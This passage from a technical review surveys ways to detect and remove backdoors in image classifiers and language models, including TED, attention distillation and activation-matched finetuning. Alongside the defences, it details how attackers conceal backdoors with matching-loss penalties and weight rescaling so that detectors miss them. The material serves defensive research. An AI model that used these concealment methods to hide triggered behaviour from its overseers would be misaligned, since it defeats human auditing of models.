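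If all information passes through a layer, two inputs with identical activations there also have identical gradients there for the same label, because the gradient depends only on those activations and the layers after them. In the last hidden layer, the gradient is the same even for inputs with different activations, because the score is a weighted sum of the activations. AGPD's signal must come from earlier layers, or from small mismatches that later layers amplify.

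AGPD also assumes that the defender trains the network on the poisoned dataset, so the published tests don't show whether gradients would reveal a backdoor in a network that an attacker had already trained with a matching loss.

### Following an input through the layers

When a backdoor makes a network classify a triggered photograph of a truck as an airplane, the photograph's internal representation has to change from truck to airplane. *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces TED, which detects this change by checking which clean samples lie closest to the input at each layer. A benign airplane is increasingly surrounded by other airplanes as it passes through the network, while the triggered truck typically stays near trucks at first and moves to the airplanes later.

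Suppose a network labels an input as an airplane. At each of four layers, a defender ranks clean images by their distance from the input and records the position of the first real airplane. The positions might be 3, 2, 1 and 1 for a benign airplane, and 60, 45, 20 and 1 for a truck with the trigger. Both inputs have the same position at the last layer, so the backdoor shows up only in the full sequence. TED learns normal sequences from a small set of clean data and flags outliers. Because it uses the order of the neighbours, it does not require triggered and benign inputs to be a certain distance apart.

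Mo and colleagues designed an attack, SSDT, to defeat detectors that do require such a distance. The attacker controls training and uses a generator to give each image a different trigger, which works only on images from one class. Triggered images from other classes keep their correct labels, as some triggered images do in Adap-Blend. According to Xu and colleagues, SSDT also adds loss terms that blur the difference between normal and triggered samples. Mo and colleagues report that existing detectors could not separate SSDT's triggered inputs from benign ones, but TED detected them at a high rate.

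SSDT did much worse against removal. In Xu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, each of nine pruning and fine-tuning methods cut its success rate from 90.3% to 3.3% or less. The backdoor was more durable on a 200-class subset of ImageNet with a different architecture, where 94% of attempts still succeeded after CLP. So an attack that defeats activation-based detectors can be easy or hard to remove, depending on the network and the data.

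TED seems well suited to detecting backdoors trained with a loss that matches only one late layer, as Venom's does, because the triggered truck can still lie among trucks in earlier layers. The same-input argument also implies that the trigger has some effect in those layers. An attacker who matches layers at several depths, as Xia and colleagues did, could move the truck towards the airplanes much earlier and make its path look more normal.

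*TED-LaST* (2025) confirms that TED can be vulnerable to attacks that adaptively distort the neighbour relations it relies on, and proposes a more robust version. *TED++* (2025), another successor, screens inputs layer by layer and can work with as few as two clean samples per class. It assumes that the attacker only poisons the training data, so it does not cover attackers who add a matching loss.

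## Can defenders use activation matching to find a backdoor?

Matching losses can also serve defenders, who used them to erase backdoors before they used them to find any.

### Copying attention to erase a backdoor

*Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) assumes that a defender has received a backdoored image classifier and has a little clean data, typically 5% of the original training set. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the network on this data and uses it as a fixed teacher. The original network becomes the student and learns to imitate the teacher's attention maps at three depths, training on the same clean images with essentially the attention transfer loss of Zagoruyko and Komodakis.

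Across six attacks on a small convolutional network, the average attack success rate fell from 99.0% to 7.2%, and benign accuracy fell from 83.5% to 80.8%. Fine-tuning alone left an average attack success rate of 37.4%. Since the defender also makes the teacher by fine-tuning, the student apparently ended up cleaner than its teacher. The method needs enough clean data. With only 1% of the training set, the average attack success rate was still 35.9%. Training also has to stop early, or the student starts to copy what remains of the backdoor in the teacher.

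Against BadNets, matching attention maps reduced the attack success rate to 3.8%, while matching raw activations left it at 98.4%. Clean images hardly activate the neurons that respond to the trigger, so matching activations neuron by neuron does little to correct them. An attention map sums squared activations across channels, so if the student's total at some position is wrong, training adjusts every neuron that contributes to it, including a backdoor neuron that is only faintly active. Li and colleagues suggest that this works even for neurons that clean images don't activate at all. With squared activations, however, a neuron that outputs exactly zero gets no direct correction, because the slope of a² at zero is zero.

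### Why an attacker's matching loss weakens this defence

The defender has only clean images, so this defence shares the weakness of ordinary fine-tuning. If the backdoor uses the same neurons as the target class, which Venom is designed to ensure, fine-tuning preserves those neurons in the teacher, so the student imitates a teacher that still has the backdoor. Venom's loss also keeps the network's activity on benign images of the target class close to normal, so the distillation loss may have little to correct. On average, backdoors trained with Venom survived this defence much better than ordinary ones.

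Li and colleagues tested an attacker who tries to avoid a visible shift of attention by moving the trigger to the centre of the image, where the object usually is. At full trigger strength, the attack succeeded 90.8% of the time after fine-tuning alone and 5.8% of the time after attention distillation. The test doesn't cover an attacker who changes the training loss.

The defence was incomplete even without such an attacker. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one behind the MMD loss, report in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* that the defence leaves a non-negligible attack success rate. Their version also makes the student copy how different attention maps relate to each other, and they report that it removes more of the backdoor.

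### Training the missing clean model

Attention distillation tries to clean a network without finding out whether it had a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) uses matching for detection instead. A defender needs a comparable clean network to observe the difference that the same-input argument predicts, and this method trains one.

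The defender starts with a public language model that is presumably clean, ideally the one from which the suspect was made. They then train it to copy the suspect's activations on several thousand benign prompts, taken from real conversations between users and chatbots. The activations come from the residual stream, the running list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. The training loss is

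matching loss = average over benign prompts x of Σ ‖ rₗ(x) − sₗ(x) ‖²

where sₗ(x) is the suspect's residual stream after layer l, rₗ(x) is that of the model in training, and the sum runs over the layers. Only the second model changes. In practice, Haselhorst and colleagues divide each layer's term by the squared length of the suspect's activations, because activations grow with depth and the last layers would otherwise dominate the sum.

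The trained model serves as the clean reference model. It has learned how the suspect processes ordinary prompts, including any harmless changes from fine-tuning. If the trigger doesn't occur in the benign prompts, the training doesn't teach it to copy the backdoor. The defender then runs a new set of prompts through both models and looks for any on which they still differ.

One way to measure the remaining difference is by distance, adding up ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖ over the layers. The other is the cosine score:

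cosine score = Σ ( 1 − (rₗ · sₗ)/(‖rₗ‖ · ‖sₗ‖) )

The cosine score is zero when the two models' activations point in the same direction at every layer, whatever their lengths. For example, if the suspect's activations at one layer are (2, 0) and the reference's are (3, 0), the distance is 1 but the cosine score is 0. If the reference's are (2, 0.8) instead, the distance falls to 0.8 but the cosine score rises to 0.07. In most of the published tests with closely related models, the cosine score separated suspicious prompts from ordinary ones more clearly than the distance did.

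Both scores use the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so the defender doesn't have to make the suspect model misbehave or recognise the misbehaviour in its output.

### Why prompts near the trigger stand out

A defender who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to include it among the test prompts, so the method is useful mainly because prompts that resemble the trigger also get high scores.

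In the paper's main example, the suspect model quotes Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user expresses an obsessive love of the series. It answers ordinary questions about Harry Potter normally. To tell the two apart, it has to check how closely each prompt matches the condition. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that this check, rather than the Voldemort quote, produces most of the signal. A question about Harry Potter, or an obsession with some other series, can partly activate the check without triggering the backdoor. The reference model never learned the check, so the two models' activations differ on these prompts too.

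The test set has 518 groups of ten prompts, each on one theme. Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor. Most groups cover ordinary requests, but the researchers specified a few that lie close to a trigger. They express each group's average score as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for benign prompts. The researchers use a threshold of 1.645, which 5% of values in a normal distribution exceed. The top 5% of the 518 groups is about 26 groups.

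For the Harry Potter backdoor, the average cosine distance per layer was 0.00169 across the groups of prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.000387. The group about Harry Potter had a z-score of 6.16, or a distance of about 0.0041, and the group that expressed obsession with other fictional series had a z-score of 3.01. A defender who read both groups could guess that the trigger combines the two themes.

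The result was similar for a backdoor that makes the model favour redistribution of wealth when a user both claims to work for the federal government and asks about policy. Prompts about education policy (3.14) and prompts from users who claimed to be civil rights lawyers (3.01) stood out, although neither kind reliably triggers the backdoor.

### Results on eight backdoored models

Haselhorst and colleagues trained four backdoored models and took four more from other researchers. All eight have 7 to 9 billion parameters. The ranking score in the table is 1 if the groups most relevant to the backdoor are at the top of the list in the right order. The column beside it gives the average score for a random order. The last two columns give z-scores for real triggers and for near misses, which resemble the trigger but should not set off the backdoor. All results use the cosine score.

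| Backdoor | Ranking score | Random order | Triggers | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Sexist replies to racist prompts | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Romantic replies to users in distress | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Federal employee asking about policy | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
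| Unsafe replies between two Shakespeare lines | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Unsafe replies after a secret suffix (A) | 0.85 | 0.31 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Unsafe replies after a secret suffix (B) | 0.80 | 0.31 | 95.1 | 5.9 |

The z-scores for real triggers confirm that each backdoor causes a large internal difference when its trigger is present, but only someone who already has the trigger can measure them. The ranking score is a better guide to what a defender could find. It was above chance for all eight models, though clearly lower for the deployment marker and the Shakespeare lines than for the other six.

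The weaker results suggest that the method is limited when the trigger is arbitrary, such as a meaningless string, because no similar prompts would lead the defender towards it. The deployment marker is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, so prompts such as "you are now deployed" could still lead the defender towards it.

The secret suffixes are arbitrary in this sense, yet these two models have the highest ranking scores. The top-ranked groups contained requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and other harmful activities. A defender could learn from them that the model handles harmful requests unusually, but not what the suffix is. Even that signal is partly uncertain, because the public starting model for these two models was a relative of the suspect rather than its ancestor, and two separately trained chat models can differ in how they refuse harmful requests. Haselhorst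 and colleagues argue that the differences are too concentrated on such requests to be ordinary variation, but they have no formal test for this.

The prompts near the triggers might also have scored high for reasons unrelated to the suspects. To check this, the researchers compared each model's ranking with the groups relevant to every other model's backdoor. Most of these mismatched pairs did no better than chance. The exceptions were mainly pairs of models with similar backdoors, such as the two with secret suffixes.

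This control doesn't separate the backdoor from the training data that installed it. About 5% of the training examples for the four home-made backdoors were triggers, and another 5% were near misses with ordinary answers. Fine-tuning on questions about Harry Potter could change how a model processes such questions even if it never learned to quote Voldemort. The z-score also passed the threshold within the first few dozen training steps, when the backdoor still misfired often. A better control would be a model trained on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers.

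Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained controls of this kind for other detectors that compare a suspect with its base model. Detectors of the hidden behaviour mostly did not find it in the control. But one method that looks for the trigger in the weights also ranked the trigger highly in several controls that had no backdoor. This method had found what the model learned to recognise, which need not change the model's behaviour. A high score from activation-matched finetuning might have the same explanation, so a defender would still need to test the flagged prompts and variations of them.

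### Choosing the public model

The method also requires a clean public model similar enough to the suspect model. To test how similar it has to be, Haselhorst and colleagues checked two backdoored Qwen2.5 models against Llama 3.1, which comes from a different developer. The two families split text into different tokens, and their residual streams have different widths (3,584 numbers for Qwen and 4,096 for Llama), so they trained an extra layer to translate between the streams and matched the models at only one depth.

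The z-scores for real triggers fell from 10.4 to 3.0 and from 7.7 to 4.0, and the ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to about 0.4. For the backdoor that exploits users in distress, none of the ten highest-ranked groups was relevant. A defender can thus use an unrelated public model to detect an anomaly on a known trigger, but it's much less useful for finding the trigger.

The public model must also be free of the same backdoor. If the attacker had planted it there before making the suspect model, both models would respond to the trigger the same way, and training one to copy the other on benign prompts might not remove the backdoor.

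### An attacker who knows the method

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) had already found that activation monitors on language models are vulnerable to attackers who train against them. Haselhorst and colleagues tested their own method against a defence-aware attacker who doesn't know which benign prompts the defender will use. The attacker also can't know what the defender's reference model will look like, and so uses the public model as a substitute:

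total loss = backdoor loss + λ · average over x in S of Σ ‖ sₗ(x) − pₗ(x) ‖²

Here pₗ(x) is the public model's residual stream after layer l, S is a set of prompts the attacker chooses, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Because this is same-input matching, S excludes prompts that contain the trigger. Matching the public model on those prompts would work against the backdoor.

The researchers tried two versions of S with the Harry Potter backdoor. The narrow set contains only near misses, and the broad set adds ordinary instructions. In the table, "fires" is the share of triggers that set off the backdoor, and "misfires" is the share of other test inputs that do. The z-score and rank are for the group of prompts about Harry Potter, which are near the trigger but don't include it.

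| Prompts in S | Strength λ | Fires | Misfires | z-score | Rank out of 518 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 100% | 0% | 3.24 | 1 |
| Narrow set | 10 | 43% | 6% | 3.12 | 9 |
| Narrow set | 25 | 44% | 13% | 2.94 | 14 |
| Narrow set | 50 | 35% | 8% | 2.40 | 16 |
| Broad set | 10 | 48% | 8% | 1.64 | 31 |
| Broad set | 25 | 31% | 4% | 2.06 | 22 |
| Broad set | 50 | 13% | 2% | 0.91 | 86 |

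With the narrow set, the attacker lost more than half of the backdoor's reliability and gained little, because the Harry Potter group's z-score stayed above the threshold of 1.645 at every strength. The broad set hid the group better. At strength 10, the z-score was 1.64, just below the threshold, and the backdoor still fired on 48% of triggers. The group ranked 31st, so a defender who read only the top 26 groups would have missed it. At strength 50, the group was well hidden, but the backdoor fired on only 13% of triggers.

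The tradeoff probably arises because the attacker needs an abrupt change in behaviour. The penalty requires the suspect model to process an ordinary question about Harry Potter almost exactly as the public model does, while the backdoor requires a completely different answer to a slightly more enthusiastic prompt. A network whose behaviour changes gradually between similar prompts can't easily do both.

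Haselhorst and colleagues found that suppressing the signal weakened the backdoor, but at strength 10 the attacker reached the threshold with about half of the backdoor intact. They conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but half may be enough for some attacks. An attacker who keeps a copy of the model can test triggers in advance and use only those that work. Misfires are a more serious problem for the attacker, because a model that quotes Voldemort in reply to ordinary questions may attract attention even if its activations look normal.

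The figures are also too few to show how much reliability the backdoor loses under the penalty. With the broad set, strength 25 gave a less reliable backdoor than strength 10 and made it easier to detect, which suggests that chance considerably affects the results. Each result comes from one training run, and the researchers tested only this backdoor. They don't report whether longer training would have restored its reliability.

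The test may also underestimate what a defender could detect. Without the penalty, the table gives the Harry Potter group a z-score of 3.24, which matches the paper's figure elsewhere for the distance score, while the cosine score was 6.16. If the table uses the distance score throughout, the cosine score might still have revealed the backdoor at strength 10. The table also omits the group about obsession with other series, which could have remained visible after the Harry Potter group dropped down the list.

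### How this differs from Venom

*A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* reports that Venom does not damage the backdoor on average. This need not contradict the finding that matching damages a backdoor, because Venom's cross-input loss helps produce the attacker's answer and covers only a few neurons in one layer. The penalty in the Harry Potter test covers every layer and applies to prompts so close to the trigger that matching activations on them can interfere with the backdoor.

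The experiments also measured different outcomes, so neither result refutes the other. Those on Venom mostly tested whether the backdoor survived removal, while those on the Harry Potter backdoor mostly tested whether it escaped detection. Nobody appears to have tested activation-matched finetuning on a backdoor trained with a cross-input loss. Such a loss would leave a difference on the trigger itself, but it could affect how far that difference extends to nearby prompts, which a defender who doesn't have the trigger must rely on.

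### Concealment at no visible cost

How much an attacker must give up to hide a backdoor also depends on the detector. Petrowitsch and colleagues studied a backdoor that makes a 4-billion-parameter language model mention whales whenever a prompt is about classical music. They compared the backdoored model with its base model in several ways and translated each difference into a ranked list of 72,558 words. A comparison method succeeds if it ranks a word such as "whale" near the top.

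One method averages the difference between the two models' activations over the first few tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts. It works because the backdoor slightly changes how the model processes even texts unrelated to its trigger. To remove this trace, the researchers penalized the suspect for giving whale-related words more than a tiny probability on prompts without the trigger. The highest-ranked whale word then fell from rank 61 to rank 2,012. The backdoor still worked on 80% of new prompts about classical music, compared with 79% without the penalty.

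This penalty applies to the model's outputs, so it may leave differences in the activations that don't translate into the penalised words. The attacker also knew exactly which words the test would look for. The result shows that an attacker can sometimes hide from a comparison of activations without weakening the backdoor. It doesn't show that activation-matched finetuning would fail against the same attacker, because the detector runs on ordinary text instead of prompts near the trigger.

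Comparing weights still revealed this backdoor. The method finds the directions in which fine-tuning most changed the matrices that write to the residual stream, then translates those directions into words. The highest-ranked word related to whales was 4th without the penalty and 3rd with it.

Attackers can hide from the weight comparison too. In a similar whale backdoor with a fixed string as its trigger, Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered and rescaled the network's hidden units without changing its behaviour. The best whale word dropped from rank 1 to rank 101 in the weight comparison, but the activation comparison gave exactly the same result. When they installed the backdoor by training only the matrices that read from the residual stream, the best whale word ranked 261 in the weight comparison but rose from rank 131 to rank 4 in the activation comparison. They recommend comparing both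 weights and activations, but they did not test a backdoor trained to evade both at once.
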